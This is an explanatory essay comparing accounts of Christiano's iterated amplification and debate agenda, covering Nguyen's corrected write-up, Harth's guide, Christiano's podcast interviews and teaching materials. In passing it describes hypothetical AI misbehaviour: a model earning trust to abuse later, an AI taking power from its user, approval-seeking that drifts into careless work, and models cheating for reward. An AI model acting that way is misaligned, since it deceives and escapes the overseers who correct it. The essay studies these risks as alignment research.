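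Nguyen wanted to make the agenda easier for technical people to work on and for nontechnical people to assess, and thought no existing resource was both complete and easy to understand. The sequence could be quite difficult. Cotra's summary and a video by Robert Miles were easy but limited in scope. Zhu's FAQ clarified important points but didn't place them in the agenda as a whole, and a long podcast interview with Christiano gave some of the intuitions but not a full picture. Nguyen also chose to be concrete and possibly wrong rather than vague, so that others could find the mistakes.

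The account begins with the problem and what success would look like, then explains what kind of safety Christiano wants. Next it covers the loop, the reasons for hoping that it could be powerful and safe, and the mechanisms that are supposed to protect it. It ends with a long list of ways the loop might fail.

Nguyen describes the loop algebraically. A model starts with ability X. Amplification adds a and distillation loses d, which leaves a new model with ability X + a − d. A round is worth doing only if a is greater than d. But the loss also gives the overseer a lead of d over the new model, the lead that Zhu relied on. Suppose each round adds 5 and loses 2. The model gains 3 per round under an overseer that is 2 ahead. If distillation loses 4 instead, the overseer's lead doubles, but the model gains only 1 per round and needs three times as many rounds to get as far. Nguyen also thought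 the loss might let developers use weaker but safer training techniques, since the new model only has to beat the previous one.

Nguyen pointed out that the overseer's extra ability comes from many weak copies working together, while the new model is stronger than any one of them. Someone therefore has to show that such a group can oversee a stronger individual.

### Christiano's corrections

Christiano read the first third to half of the draft in the summer of 2020. Nguyen printed Christiano's comments word for word beneath the passages they corrected, left the passages unchanged, and apologised for the loss of readability. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* had also included Christiano's replies in the text, but there he was answering a critic. Nguyen was only trying to describe the agenda, so the comments show where a careful reader of the earlier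 material could still misunderstand it. Nguyen did not trace each mistake to a source, though the list of resources makes some sources likely.

| Nguyen's text | Christiano's comment | What it suggests about earlier explanations |
|---|---|---|
| IDA is a safe and powerful version of self-play | It should compete with all of reinforcement learning, and with deep learning more broadly | Cotra and Christiano both explained the loop through a program that plays Go |
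| IDA should prevent catastrophic mistakes | It should prevent only intentional catastrophic actions | Cotra's summary never defines alignment, and "safe" seems to cover both |
| One system improves until it is the strongest possible AI | It becomes the best AI that available data, computation and methods can produce; he expected many narrower systems | Cotra's pseudocode has one model and no stopping point |
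| The process could take seconds or millennia | It runs in parallel with training and takes exactly as long | Cotra described separate rounds, although the 2018 paper had already merged them |
| The AI carries out both steps, which makes it self-improving | Both steps are programs that call the model, so no AI has to run them | Earlier writers discussed the person in the loop far more than the software around it |
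| The AI does what its user would approve of | The approval comes from a person working with a team of AIs | Zhu's rating from 1 to 5 sounds like one person's reaction |
| Corrigibility implies intent alignment | He didn't really think so, though he might have said it | Christiano's old statements stayed online with no sign of which ones he still held |
| The agenda helps to explain why repeating the two steps could be powerful | Other people already had that covered | Zhu had warned that readers were mistaking the loop for the whole agenda |

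The mistake about self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, is understandable because Christiano and colleagues described their method as closely related to expert iteration, which AlphaGo Zero also uses. Both AlphaGo Zero and the early paper on expert iteration used board games, but Christiano said this was a coincidence. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, applies the same framework to single-player games. The distinction matters for competitiveness as well as terminology. Christiano thought that the most capable systems might come from imitation learning, in which case a safe version of self-play would be a safe version of a method nobody was using.

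Nguyen gets the second point right in the opening summary, which describes an AI that never intentionally optimises for something harmful. A few paragraphs later, though, Nguyen promises an AI that makes no catastrophic mistakes. The information was available in Zhu's FAQ, which had listed problems that the assistants were not meant to solve, but it's hard to distinguish motive from competence when using a word like "safe". Christiano added that the danger also depends on how people use a well-intentioned AI. They can make it more competent or keep it away from jobs in which a failure would be catastrophic, as they would with a human assistant.

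Christiano explained why training on approval may be acceptable inside the loop, even if it would be too limiting on its own, a step that most explanations lacked. An AI that maximises approval might seem limited by what its overseer can evaluate, but he argued that this doesn't matter if the AI is supposed to be weaker than its overseer anyway, since it can defer to the overseer's judgement of long-term effects. The sequence presents approval-direction as background, so its readers could easily take it for an earlier idea that the loop had replaced.

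In his comment on corrigibility, Christiano withdrew a view he had apparently once held. In April 2018 he had described an AI that pursues a correct definition of his long-term values, and takes power from him in the short term to do so, as aligned but not corrigible. Nguyen concluded that corrigibility was stricter than intent alignment and therefore implied it. Christiano replied that the implication was unimportant in either direction, and that three other claims did matter: an intent-aligned agent will try to be corrigible if its user wants that, it will probably succeed if corrigibility is easy, and corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome.

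One reader still could not see how corrigibility differed from intent alignment, and asked what a corrigible AI that was not intent-aligned would look like. One reply described the opposite, an agent that is aligned but not corrigible. A user who trusts an agent's guesses may want it to act alone, or may want its behaviour to be predictable to others, and an agent that respects this wish fits that description. Another reader took an example from a novel, in which part of a character's mind pursues a mistaken version of the character's goals but lets itself be deleted. Somebody answered that this part was also aligned under Christiano's definition, because it was trying to do the right thing. Nobody in the thread gave an example that everyone accepted.

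### Errors left in view

Rohin Shah covered the account in issue 113 of the *Alignment Newsletter* and called it significantly more comprehensive than past descriptions. He found it more useful to see Nguyen's first idea and then the correction than to read only the corrected version, because the mistakes were probably common. Oliver Habryka curated the post on LessWrong after delaying partly because of its length. He agreed with Shah, saying that the contrast between the initial and corrected ideas had helped him find the right interpretation more effectively than either would have alone.

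Both of them already knew the field well. Nguyen expected the account to help most those who knew least about IDA, but they have a harder job because they must absorb a claim and then discard it a line later. Nobody compared the two formats on beginners. Still, Nguyen's text shows the reasoning that made a mistake attractive, which a polished explanation leaves out. Dai's list of resolved confusions gives the mistaken reading of each term in a few words, without that reasoning.

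### The part that Christiano did not read

Christiano's last comment comes just before Nguyen's explanation of AlphaGo Zero, so everything on HCH, the safety mechanisms and the possible failures has no corrections from him. Nguyen reminded readers in the comments not to take the second half at face value. It repeats at least one mistake that Christiano had already corrected. Nguyen writes that a competitive system will probably have to be self-improving, carrying out amplification and distillation on itself, but Christiano had objected that an AI doesn't need to run the process.

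In a footnote, Nguyen also disagreed with Cotra, who had described amplification as an interactive process directed by human decisions. Nguyen thought this was plausible while the AI is still learning how to split tasks, but that the AI would later have to carry out the steps alone to compete with systems that have no human in the loop. One reader asked how people could still correct such an AI, as Nguyen's summary says they can, if another AI oversees it. One possible answer was that people might no longer supervise each step but could still demand a change to the algorithm, and the AI would let them make it. Human control would then depend entirely on the AI's corrigibility.

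Nguyen explained HCH through a person called Rosa. Rosa's copies can include pointers in their messages, so one copy can refer another to a third that has had a useful insight. This is close to what Zhu called strong HCH. Nguyen wrote that the result does not depend on how hard a task Rosa could do alone. A reader called this speculative and pointed out that Nguyen also requires Rosa to be above some threshold of general ability. Nguyen answered that the result depends on Rosa's way of reasoning but not on, for example, her working memory, and admitted this might not make sense.

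Nguyen's treatment of informed oversight goes further than Zhu's audit. Nguyen gives two reasons why an overseer must know why a model acts as well as what it does. The model may be aiming at consequences the overseer hasn't noticed, or it may do something good for a bad reason, such as gaining trust it can abuse later. Christiano's proposed solution was ascription universality. A system has this property if its beliefs on every question, including what a simpler system is trying to do, are at least as good as those of any sufficiently simpler system. An overseer with this property would understand a model at least as well as the model understands itself, so the model could hide nothing from it. The distilled model uses less computation than the amplified system that trains it, so the condition might hold if the gap is large enough. Nobody had specified how to measure the gap or how large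 it must be, and Christiano expected to change the definition.

Nguyen then describes a conflict between two of the safety measures. A model in training might produce a message that corrupts its overseer. Security amplification, which Nguyen explains at length along with reliability amplification, guards against such messages by letting each part of the overseer see very little. But this makes it much harder for the overseer to understand what the model is doing as a whole.

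The list of possible failures includes several that Christiano's sequence leaves out or mentions only briefly:

- Some tasks may not split at all. Nine people cannot complete a pregnancy in one month, and Nguyen suspected that writing poetry might be similar.
- Yudkowsky had argued that if a tree of people is far more intelligent than a person, the extra intelligence must come from how they interact. An interaction that can turn ordinary minds into a very powerful system might also turn corrigible parts into an incorrigible one.
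- Splitting may work better for some tasks than for others. Using an idea of Wei Dai's, Nguyen imagined a system that improves nuclear weapons more easily than it finds ways for people to keep the peace.
- Corrigibility may not be stable. An AI that wants approval might find that slightly careless work is more efficient and earns more of it, and become gradually less careful.

Even if the agenda achieves its goal, the uneven abilities are a serious problem because they can cause harm without any part of the system having bad goals. The point about careless work challenges the claim that corrigibility repairs itself. Its strength depends on whether the overseer notices the carelessness, so Christiano could answer that the failure lies in oversight. But then the self-repair argument depends on informed oversight, which has to work before corrigibility can be reassuring.

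Issa Rice objected to Nguyen's division of the work, in which amplification makes the system more capable and distillation reduces the computation it needs. Rice had learned from a conversation with Shah that amplification should also save computation, since otherwise developers could just train a model to imitate humans for longer. A model can improve by training on more examples from the same teacher or on examples from a better one. Amplification provides the better teacher, and using both methods should take less computation than only adding examples. Rice called this one of the most confusing things about IDA and was not sure of having fully understood it.

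The toy experiments of 2018 support only part of this, since amplification saved the teacher's time but used more computation per question.

### Harth begins with the training signal

Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, took a narrower subject and started instead with the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Training changes a model so that it scores well on some signal. Outer alignment means the signal matches what people want. If the trained model does some optimising of its own, inner alignment means it optimises for what the signal rewards. A language model trained only to predict the next word is not outer aligned, because its objective doesn't include being helpful. Neither is a system trained to give answers that people like, since people can like a false answer.

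Harth's central claim was that it is hard to define a training procedure that works for very capable systems and is not misaligned in this outer sense. He thought this would hold even if progress were gradual, people could test every system and switch it off, and AI took another 50 years to overtake them. His main evidence was that researchers had taken a long time to invent any formal scheme that was not clearly misaligned in this way, and that IDA and debate were two of the few they had. Outer alignment was one of his four requirements. A scheme also needs either inner alignment or a model that does no optimising of its own, and it has to be competitive in both the resources needed for training and the performance of the finished model.

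This states the problem more precisely than Cotra's choice between safe, narrow training and dangerous, broad training. It also returns to the 2018 paper's starting point, that nobody can judge work beyond human scale. From there Harth derives the idea that IDA and debate share, which is that if people cannot provide the training signal alone, the system they are training has to help them.

### Hannah and the questions she can split

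Harth calls the human Hannah. The first model to learn from her is slightly worse at answering questions, but it may take milliseconds where she needs hours. To show why such a model would help her, Harth asks readers to imagine a slightly duller copy of themselves that thinks 10,000 times faster. In one hour, this copy could do 10,000 hours of thinking, or about 14 months without a break.

In Harth's account, the models improve each round while Hannah remains the same person, which avoids the misreading that the amplified system replaces her. If every imitation were perfect, the rounds would build a tree of Hannahs, and a tree with infinitely many layers would be HCH.

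He cautioned that the models have to answer quickly, while the system they imitate thinks for much longer, so a new model can match it only if a faster way to solve the problem exists. For example, an HCH tree could play perfect chess by asking each copy to explore the game after one possible move, and so on to the end of every possible game, but no model trained by IDA could do that. For some tasks, therefore, better training may not be able to reduce Nguyen's loss d to zero.

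Harth's Factored Cognition Hypothesis states that every question can be broken into easier ones whose answers determine the answer to the original. For the scheme to work, repeated splitting must end in questions that a smart person can answer in about 15 minutes. Harth also considers a single round, in which the eighth model can answer very hard questions and Hannah wants to answer a slightly harder one. She has to find subquestions that are no more than very hard. If she can't, because none exist or because she isn't clever enough to find them, progress may stop at that level, even if splitting works at every other level.

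Harth applied the hypothesis only to what he called "stock IDA", in which amplification means giving a human access to the latest model. Another method of amplification could avoid the hypothesis, but the result would no longer approximate HCH and would need a different argument for outer alignment.

### A slice of the tree and a path through it

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposed debate and has described it as a variant of IDA. In Harth's version, a model debates a copy of itself before a human judge, Hannah. The first debater answers a question and supports its answer with a chain of steps. The second picks the step it considers wrong, and the rest of the chain no longer matters. The first debater has to defend the disputed step by breaking it into smaller ones, the second attacks one of those, and they continue until the disputed step is small enough for Hannah to judge.

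The judge follows two rules. A debater who changes the subject instead of defending the disputed step loses immediately, and whoever is right about the last small step wins the whole debate. The second rule looks unfair, since the argument might contain a mistake somewhere else, but Harth justifies it by saying that the critic was free to attack any step and chose this one, so if the attack fails here, it would have failed everywhere.

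IDA and debate use different parts of the same tree. In the tree of 121 questions, each question above the bottom level has three subquestions. In a single IDA training step, Hannah deals with one question and its three subquestions, which Harth calls a local slice. A debate follows one path of five questions from the top of the tree to the bottom. If the tree grows to 88,573 questions, the slice still has four questions and the path has only 11. Path length grows with the logarithm of the tree's size, so debate transcripts could stay short even for very hard problems.

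The tree of 121 has 81 such paths, and a debate examines one. Harth quotes Irving's explanation that one is enough because the debaters choose the path that is most dangerous for the argument. If just one of the 81 bottom answers is wrong, a random path would reach it one time in 81, while a critic who knows where it is can get there in four moves. If the critic doesn't know, the judge will see a valid step and approve a wrong answer. Harth accepts that debate may fail when the critic is too weak to find the flaw.

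| | IDA | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the tree used in one training step | A question and its subquestions | One path from top to bottom |
| Who finds the subquestions | Hannah, perhaps with a model's help | The debaters |
| What the person has to get right | The split and the combined answer | The winner, at every level of skill up to superintelligence |
| Where it may break | At a level where Hannah cannot split the question | Where the critic misses the flaw or the judge picks the wrong winner |

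Harth also thought that debate in this form would probably cost too much to train, because a human has to judge every round. Developers would have to train a second model to imitate the judge, which brings new difficulties. The 2018 experiments on IDA also used a second model for this reason, so the two methods differ less here than they seem to. Either can go wrong if the second model imitates the human poorly.

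In 2018 Christiano wrote that debate did not obviously fit his framework, but he and Irving expected that either both methods would work or neither would. Beth Barnes told Filan that the methods are connected through oversight, because an alignment technique needs an overseer who knows everything the model knows, and debate is one fairly efficient way to create one. Harth never mentions informed oversight, which would have given his readers a reason to compare the methods besides the shape of the tree.

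### What the training signal leaves out

The guide does not cover approval, and Harth explains part of the reason in a footnote. A developer could use IDA to train an assistant that acts on its own, or a system that only answers questions. Harth preferred the question-answering system for safety and wrote with it in mind, but said this might not represent the original agenda. Christiano's essays on approval are mostly about which actions an AI should take, so the topic hardly comes up in a guide where the AI only answers questions.

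Harth also leaves out corrigibility. He requires distillation to preserve alignment, so that an honest Hannah, for example, produces an honest model, but he doesn't explain why a small loss of honesty in one round wouldn't become a large one after fifty. He doesn't mention security either. Hannah may read whatever the models send her, so she resembles the high-bandwidth overseer that Saunders had distinguished from Christiano's preferred design two years earlier.

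The outer-alignment framing also fits poorly with one of Harth's own examples. He considers a system misaligned if training rewards it for answers that people like, yet he allows developers to distill by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. If Hannah provides that reward with a model's help, she will be harder to fool than she would be alone, but her opinion is still a proxy for the truth. Dai had listed this problem in 2019 as one that earlier writing on IDA had neglected. Harth's argument is clearest when each model copies the amplified system, because then the tree of Hannahs shows what the model is supposed to become.

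Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, thought the guide was worth recommending but made three criticisms. One was that Harth didn't explain why gradual progress and an off switch would not help with outer alignment. Harth only asserts that people cannot build an outer-aligned system unless they know how. The reason is probably that more time and control let people discover a bad signal without giving them a good one.

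Shimi also asked why debate extends what a human can supervise. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, and checking one part of an argument is easier still. Harth agreed and promised to add something, and a footnote in the guide now refers to the formal result. Assuming perfect debaters, a judge who can solve only problems in P (those solvable in a reasonable number of steps) can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE (those solvable with a reasonable amount of memory). PSPACE probably contains far harder problems than P.

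Shimi asked why anyone should read this guide instead of the explanations it lists. Harth answered that they had all confused him, that there was little introductory writing on debate, and that Nguyen's account had not been published when he wrote his own. He also wanted an easy introduction to his upcoming sequence on factored cognition, which is why the guide gives that topic so much space.

| Part of the agenda | Nguyen | Harth |
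|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Full: an AI that tries to paint a wall whatever colour its user wants, with Christiano's corrections | Weak: a footnote defines it as outer and inner alignment together |
| Competitiveness | Full: the reason for it and the ways it could fail | Good: separate tests for training and performance |
| Training on approval | Good: the main text is partly wrong, and the comments fix it | Absent |
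| The loop | Full: algebra, AlphaGo Zero and further examples | Full: Hannah, one step at a time |
| Decomposition and HCH | Full: Rosa, universality and objections, all unreviewed | Full: the hypothesis, what it requires of each round, and the chess caveat |
| Corrigibility | Full: the case for it and several criticisms | Absent |
| Informed oversight | Full: ascription universality and its conflict with security | Absent |
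| Protection against rare failures | Good: adversarial training and both other kinds of amplification, but not meta-execution | Weak: inner alignment is a requirement, with a possible method only for debate |
| What is unsolved | Full: three kinds of failure, with critics' arguments | Good: the four requirements and the doubts about splitting |

One reader who had read or skimmed every explanation of IDA on Harth's list thought his guide was the best, both overall and on how IDA relates to debate. Another found it helpful but came away thinking that IDA and HCH were the same. Harth had distinguished them with the phrase "insofar as the imitation step works" and the example of perfect chess, though his diagrams replace each model with more copies of Hannah.

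## Podcast interviews

Nguyen thought that a long podcast interview with Christiano gave some of his intuitions but not a full picture. That description fits episode 44 of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its research director, Robert Wiblin, interviewed Christiano in two sessions for the episode, which lasts almost four hours and came out in October 2018, shortly before the sequence began. According to the description of a reissue, *Three* (2018), Wiblin considered it the top resource for people who want to influence how AI develops.

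### Ninety minutes of strategy first

Amplification comes up about an hour and a half into the conversation and fills roughly 6 per cent of the transcript, or perhaps a quarter of an hour. Wiblin said he wanted to begin with strategy because he understood it better than the technical material, so the conversation first covered competition between developers, honest organisations, the speed of AI progress and personal savings.

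This order helps because the strategy explains why the scheme has to be so ambitious. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, since anyone who develops AI slowly while others hurry will fall behind. He found "arms race", the phrase in Zhu's FAQ, too narrow, because faster technology brings a larger share of the world's unclaimed resources even if nobody fights over them. He guessed that without competitive pressure the problem would still be about a third as large, because most people would want the benefits of AI soon.

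He also expected perhaps two years to pass between AI having a very large economic effect and AI doing literally everything. Most people would call that fast, but many alignment researchers expected days, weeks or months. Christiano thought that whoever first built human-level AI would do so in a world that already had a lot of AI nearly as good, so they couldn't choose one safe, well-defined task and use it to gain a decisive lead. People would want AI for every kind of task, and an aligned system would have to compete at all of them. The posts in the sequence require aligned AI to be competitive but say much less about the conditions that make this necessary.

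### Twenty overseers, one step behind

Wiblin asked about "iterated intelligence distillation and amplification", adding "intelligence" to the name Cotra had used. Christiano called it "iterative amplification" and explained it without mentioning distillation. He began with an assumption he saw in much existing alignment work, that a human can understand or evaluate what the AI is doing. This suggested splitting the problem into training an aligned AI when the overseer is smarter than it is, and producing such an overseer. For the second part, he relied on the usual loop, in which copies of the current AI assist a human, who has very little left to do by the end.

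Wiblin asked how this group could be smarter than the AI it was training. Christiano told him to suppose that the AI thinks for two seconds before each decision and is overseen by 20 copies that also think for two seconds each, so 40 seconds of thought go into judging each decision. He compared this to one smart person whose decisions are checked by 20 people who are very slightly less smart. The difference is one gradient step, a single small adjustment to the model during training. He called it an open question whether the team could divide up the work well enough.

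Cotra's summary has a series of separate assistants, but in this interview Christiano described a model judged by a team of copies that are identical to it when it acts. The team scores the action, training makes higher-scoring actions more likely, and the improved model supplies the next team. The team has an advantage over the model because it has many members, whereas Zhu attributed the auditor's advantage to what distillation loses. Nguyen later missed that amplification runs alongside training, which Christiano had explained in the interview only in a technical answer about how the team's scores change the model.

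Training a powerful model takes many such small steps, so errors could accumulate. At this point Christiano said only that the AI would hopefully remain aligned at each step.

The team scores the model's actions, which provides the incentive to behave well, and tries to make sure that the model behaves reliably. To improve reliability, the team might use adversarial training, with invented situations that the model ideally can't distinguish from real use, or examine the model's reasoning. Christiano said that researchers did not yet understand well how to make a model reliable.

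Wiblin summarised the team's work as mainly designing scenarios to test the smarter AI. Christiano broadly agreed but pointed out that invented scenarios were only one way to make the model reliable, and that a major part of the team's work was scoring ordinary behaviour on realistic examples. An interviewer who restates an explanation in his own words shows which part he has overemphasised, and the speaker can correct it immediately, whereas similar misunderstandings on the blog lasted for months or years.

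Christiano said he hoped the team could break "how good was this action?" into slightly easier tasks, but he didn't give an example of a question being split up, and Wiblin didn't ask for one. A listener would learn that the team divides its work but not how, which the 2018 paper shows with its transit example.

### The particle accelerator

A quotation near the top of the episode's web page describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The person in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they don't understand it. Always rejecting such proposals would permanently rule out much of what the AI could do. Christiano used this example, the interview's most vivid one of work that nobody can judge, to introduce debate. Someone who reads only the quotation could easily think it was about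 amplification.

Christiano used physics again to explain his doubts. He imagined a smart person who is well practised at judging debates but doesn't know calculus. This person has to decide between two quantum physicists arguing about an experiment. The judge can't learn calculus or quantum mechanics during the debate, but the verdict depends on both. Christiano could imagine this working but called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". He saw the same difficulty in amplification, where a team has to solve a problem that no member understands as a whole.

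Wiblin asked how much it would help to raise a judge's accuracy from 60 to 70 or 80 per cent. Christiano answered that a judge who was wrong at random 40 per cent of the time would be fine, because random errors average out. The danger is a judge who consistently gets certain subjects or considerations wrong. Voting among copies of a model likewise reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

Christiano linked the two methods by saying that both use AI to help people evaluate AI. Beth Barnes set a stricter condition in her interview with Filan, saying that the overseer has to know everything the model knows. The difference matters because an overseer can be smarter than a model overall and still not know something the model has learned. Barnes's explanation therefore leads directly to informed oversight, while someone who heard Christiano's could think that a clever enough team was sufficient.

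### Objections and odds

A listener had written to Wiblin that many people considered IDA the most promising approach, largely because it was the only real proposal anyone had made. Christiano mentioned debate as another, then described criticisms of his own. Some critics considered it hopeless, either because organising 20 AIs into an aligned group smarter than its members would already require a full solution to alignment, or because nobody could make the trained model reliable in unfamiliar situations. Others thought it unnecessary, because AI safety would turn out to be easier than he feared, or because people needed only an AI that could take one action that greatly improved their position. The sequence leaves out most of the criticism, so this short answer gave listeners a better idea of the objections than readers of the sequence got.

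Much later, Wiblin asked for the best arguments behind MIRI's pessimism. One is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having offspring but produced people who want many other things. Training might likewise produce a model that behaves well during training but has a different goal. Christiano replied that developers can try to prevent this, which did not happen in evolution. In his example, an adversary notices that people care about art, puts them in environments full of opportunities to make it, and penalizes those who then have no children. He thought the analogy showed a possible problem, but not that every attempt to solve it would fail.

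The discussion also covered what happens to the human's role over time, which Issa Rice had found many explanations got wrong. Christiano said that people would adjust the AI's training early on and that AI systems would later do most of this work. Wiblin asked whether humans would eventually disappear from the process. Christiano imagined people giving their last input in 2042 because they had a system they trusted to do well enough by human standards. That system would not have been trained on anything from 2043, so it would have to be robust enough to help train a successor that could handle that year. Even without further human input, the process would still be anchored to what a human would have said.

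Wiblin asked how Christiano's disagreement with MIRI would look to someone visiting the world 50 years later. Christiano gave about a 50 to 60 per cent chance that his view would seem clearly right compared with MIRI's, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would seem clearly wrong. In the remaining cases, both sides might have been wrong in important ways.

### Putting the pieces together

Christiano explained the rest of the agenda at various points in the conversation. He discussed prosaic AI only after the scheme, although it shows what kind of system the scheme is for. He said an alignment researcher can treat machine learning as a black box that produces outputs, receives a score for each one and gradually improves. What is inside the box doesn't much matter. Amplification is a way to produce the scores, so hearing this first would have made the role of the 20 overseers easier to understand.

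Christiano returned to decomposition when Wiblin asked about Ought. He was on Ought's board and had made his largest AI safety donation of the previous year to it. He said that people can more easily judge a machine learning system's work when it handles only a small piece of a task, a reason for splitting tasks that the other explanations seldom stress. Christiano explained corrigibility most clearly when Wiblin asked what people in the effective altruism community were getting wrong. He thought many of them imagined giving an AI an explicit goal, when they should have been thinking about AI that helps people understand and correct it.

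In the part on careers, Christiano said that many alignment problems will probably appear first as security problems. For example, an AI assistant that makes purchases might behave badly on only a tiny set of inputs. Ordinary use might not reveal this for a long time, but a thief has a reason to search for those inputs. This example is a more concrete case for protecting against rare failures than most of the written accounts offer.

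The transcript also contains errors, such as "endured amplification" for "iterated amplification" and "courageables" for something like "corrigible". Where it describes an important job of safety teams as making "the AI blind", Christiano must have said "aligned".

| Part of the agenda | Coverage | Where it comes up in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Full | Christiano's first answer |
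| Competitiveness | Full | Competition and the speed of AI progress, long before the scheme |
| Training on approval | Good | The team's scores, though not as a separate idea |
| The loop | Good | Twenty copies and one training step; distillation has no name |
| Decomposition and HCH | Good | Mainly the part on Ought; no HCH and no worked example |
| Corrigibility | Good | MIRI and effective altruism; little on why it should repair itself |
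| Informed oversight | Weak | The team tests the model and may look inside it |
| Protection against rare failures | Good | Adversarial training and attackers; no reliability or security amplification |
| What is unsolved | Full | Critics' objections, probabilities and a list of obstacles |

The interview explains better than the posts why anyone would want the scheme and how unsure Christiano was about it. It explains the mechanism less well, though its description of a team one training step behind the model is more exact than Cotra's description of separate generations. Its scores are somewhat too high because they count everything Christiano said over almost four hours. Someone who listened only to the quarter of an hour on amplification would miss most of the material on competitiveness, decomposition and corrigibility.

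The obstacles Christiano listed were that developers needed more engineering experience and that AI was not yet good enough to hold interesting debates. He thought it realistic that people could soon use such a procedure to train a powerful AI, and that the most important task was finding out whether they should. He also suggested open questions for people outside machine learning. Computer scientists could study which tasks split well, and philosophers could study when debate leads to the truth.

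### Later interviews

Christiano returned the following August in *#62* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Wiblin warned that this conversation was heavy on jargon and suggested that newcomers start with the first one. Christiano said that one recent mistake was not communicating his overall view of the problem very well, especially to people with more ordinary reasons for scepticism. He was trying to write a reasonably complete and current statement that would make sense to people who had not spent years thinking in what he called a "very weird style".

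He also said he had once believed that an AI needed to understand exactly what people want over the very long term, but now thought it could be enough for the AI to respect their short-term preferences, provided they stayed informed, in control and able to change course. Blog readers have to work out this change by comparing posts from different years. Amplification and debate were also converging at OpenAI, where people who had started with one were running experiments that looked more like the other.

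A week later, Christiano spoke to researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He remembered mainly that his first interview with Wiblin "was a lot of words". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that failure to align AI makes the future about 10 per cent worse in expectation, then said he had made the number up and that all his numbers would be different if they asked again. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on the odds he gave Wiblin, which are more useful as a sign of his uncertainty than as measurements.

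The interviewers' summary describes him as relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, reported his view that the research would probably be useful even if human-level AI did not resemble existing systems. According to AI Impacts, this is because the research is likely to share subproblems with whatever matters later. This is a weaker claim than saying the scheme will work.

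Christiano had left OpenAI by the time Filan interviewed him in December 2021. In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session that spring, he said he left largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems. Filan began the interview with the danger from AI, and Christiano described it with comparisons that don't appear in his early posts. He said misaligned AI would be like having ten bad employees for every human, and those employees might also control the means of replacing them. He also compared humanity to a very rich person who gives orders but finds that nothing ever happens, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. These comparisons make intent alignment easy to grasp because neither depends on the AI being incompetent.

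Interviewers have continued to put strategy first. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the segment on Christiano's alignment research starts almost two hours in, after timelines, AI takeover and responsible scaling policies. His timeline estimates are therefore easy to follow over the years. In 2018 he gave a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years. In 2021 he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would take over most jobs within ten years. In November 2026 he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

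Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, recorded that last estimate and Christiano's view of the plans for alignment. Christiano expected better grading of what models do, and fixes for the ways they cheat to earn reward, to help for the next few generations. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the remaining hope was that AI systems would find the solution themselves as they rapidly improved. In 2018 he had also counted on AI to help align its successors, but he was trying to work out the procedure beforehand.

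## Videos, lessons and course readings

Christiano's first interview with Wiblin didn't get to amplification until an hour and a half in. People teaching the scheme could start with it, but they had to decide what to show beginners first.

### A video and four weeks of lessons

Robert Miles makes videos about AI safety, and in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021) he discussed why YouTube is such a good way to communicate research. The title of his video on IDA, *How to Keep Improving When You're Better Than Any Teacher*, presents the problem as one of skill, since a student that has surpassed everyone still has to learn from something.

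Miles uses game-playing AI to explain the answer. As in Cotra's comparison with Go, the program learns from a slower version of itself. *AGISF Week 4*, the text of a March 2023 course session at the École normale supérieure in Paris, recommends the video to anyone who needs the AlphaZero example explained step by step.

Nguyen considered the video limited in scope. A game also has a built-in rule for winning, so the example explains why the loop makes a system stronger, but not why the result should be safe when people have to define success themselves.

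Another team reworked Christiano's sequence, with his permission, as lessons on Grasple, an online learning platform. They posted new lessons every Thursday for four weeks. The third section condensed the posts that describe the scheme into a single lesson and added the first of a series of videos, which also appeared on YouTube. Merging the posts was sensible because Christiano had left readers to pick the clearest of several versions, which is hard for a newcomer. Unlike the posts, the lessons required an account.

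### Askell pairs amplification with debate

Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, started from the limits of human judgement in her 2019 slides, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Iterated Amplification and Debate*. They open with the heading "Human feedback is not scalable" and a graph that plots the reward a person predicts and the actual reward against AI strength. Beyond human level, an AI's behaviour may be too complex for people to judge or perform. Askell adds that nobody can specify human values precisely enough for a machine learning system.

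Her remedy for both is to break a task down until a person can handle the pieces. Securing a large network of servers and routers, for example, means considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest subtasks are questions such as whether one line in a log file is suspicious. The subtask about interactions matters a great deal, because an attacker may use a router to reach a server, and two people who each inspect one machine could both miss the attack. The same problem arises with the log line if it looks suspicious only next to other lines.

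Askell's other example is how to distribute all public health resources. It ends with a fact that anyone can check, that saving 20 minutes of someone's life is better than saving 10 minutes of it, all else being equal. Almost everybody will agree, but this doesn't settle whether 20 minutes for one person is better than 10 minutes each for three people, and dividing a health budget consists largely of questions like that. The slides show what an easy question looks like but don't explain how to combine the answers.

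Five slides then cover debate alone, and only one covers amplification alone. Askell presents debate as a way to learn how people reason as well as what they conclude. In her simplest example, one AI recommends a red road bike and the other a blue fixed-gear bike. The first says the road bike is easier to ride on the local hills, and the second concedes.

In a harder example, experts argue about a quantum algorithm before a non-expert judge. Red describes a step that takes a small amount from one amplitude and adds the same amount to another. Blue cites an encyclopedia's statement that the total probability must stay the same, and adds that probabilities are the squares of amplitudes. If the amplitudes are 0.8 and 0.6, their squares add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second makes both 0.7, and the squares then add up to only 0.98, which a judge can check with a calculator. Christiano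 had told Wiblin that he found the prospect of a judge without calculus ruling on quantum physics intimidating. Blue's objection needs no calculus, but other mistakes may not have such a short objection.

Amplification comes after all this, in a single diagram of the usual steps. The last slide compares the methods. In amplification, a questioner and an answerer alternate until they reach simple questions, while in debate two AIs take turns trying to convince the human. The slides explain why amplification exists but show only one round of it.

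### A friend who writes bad novels

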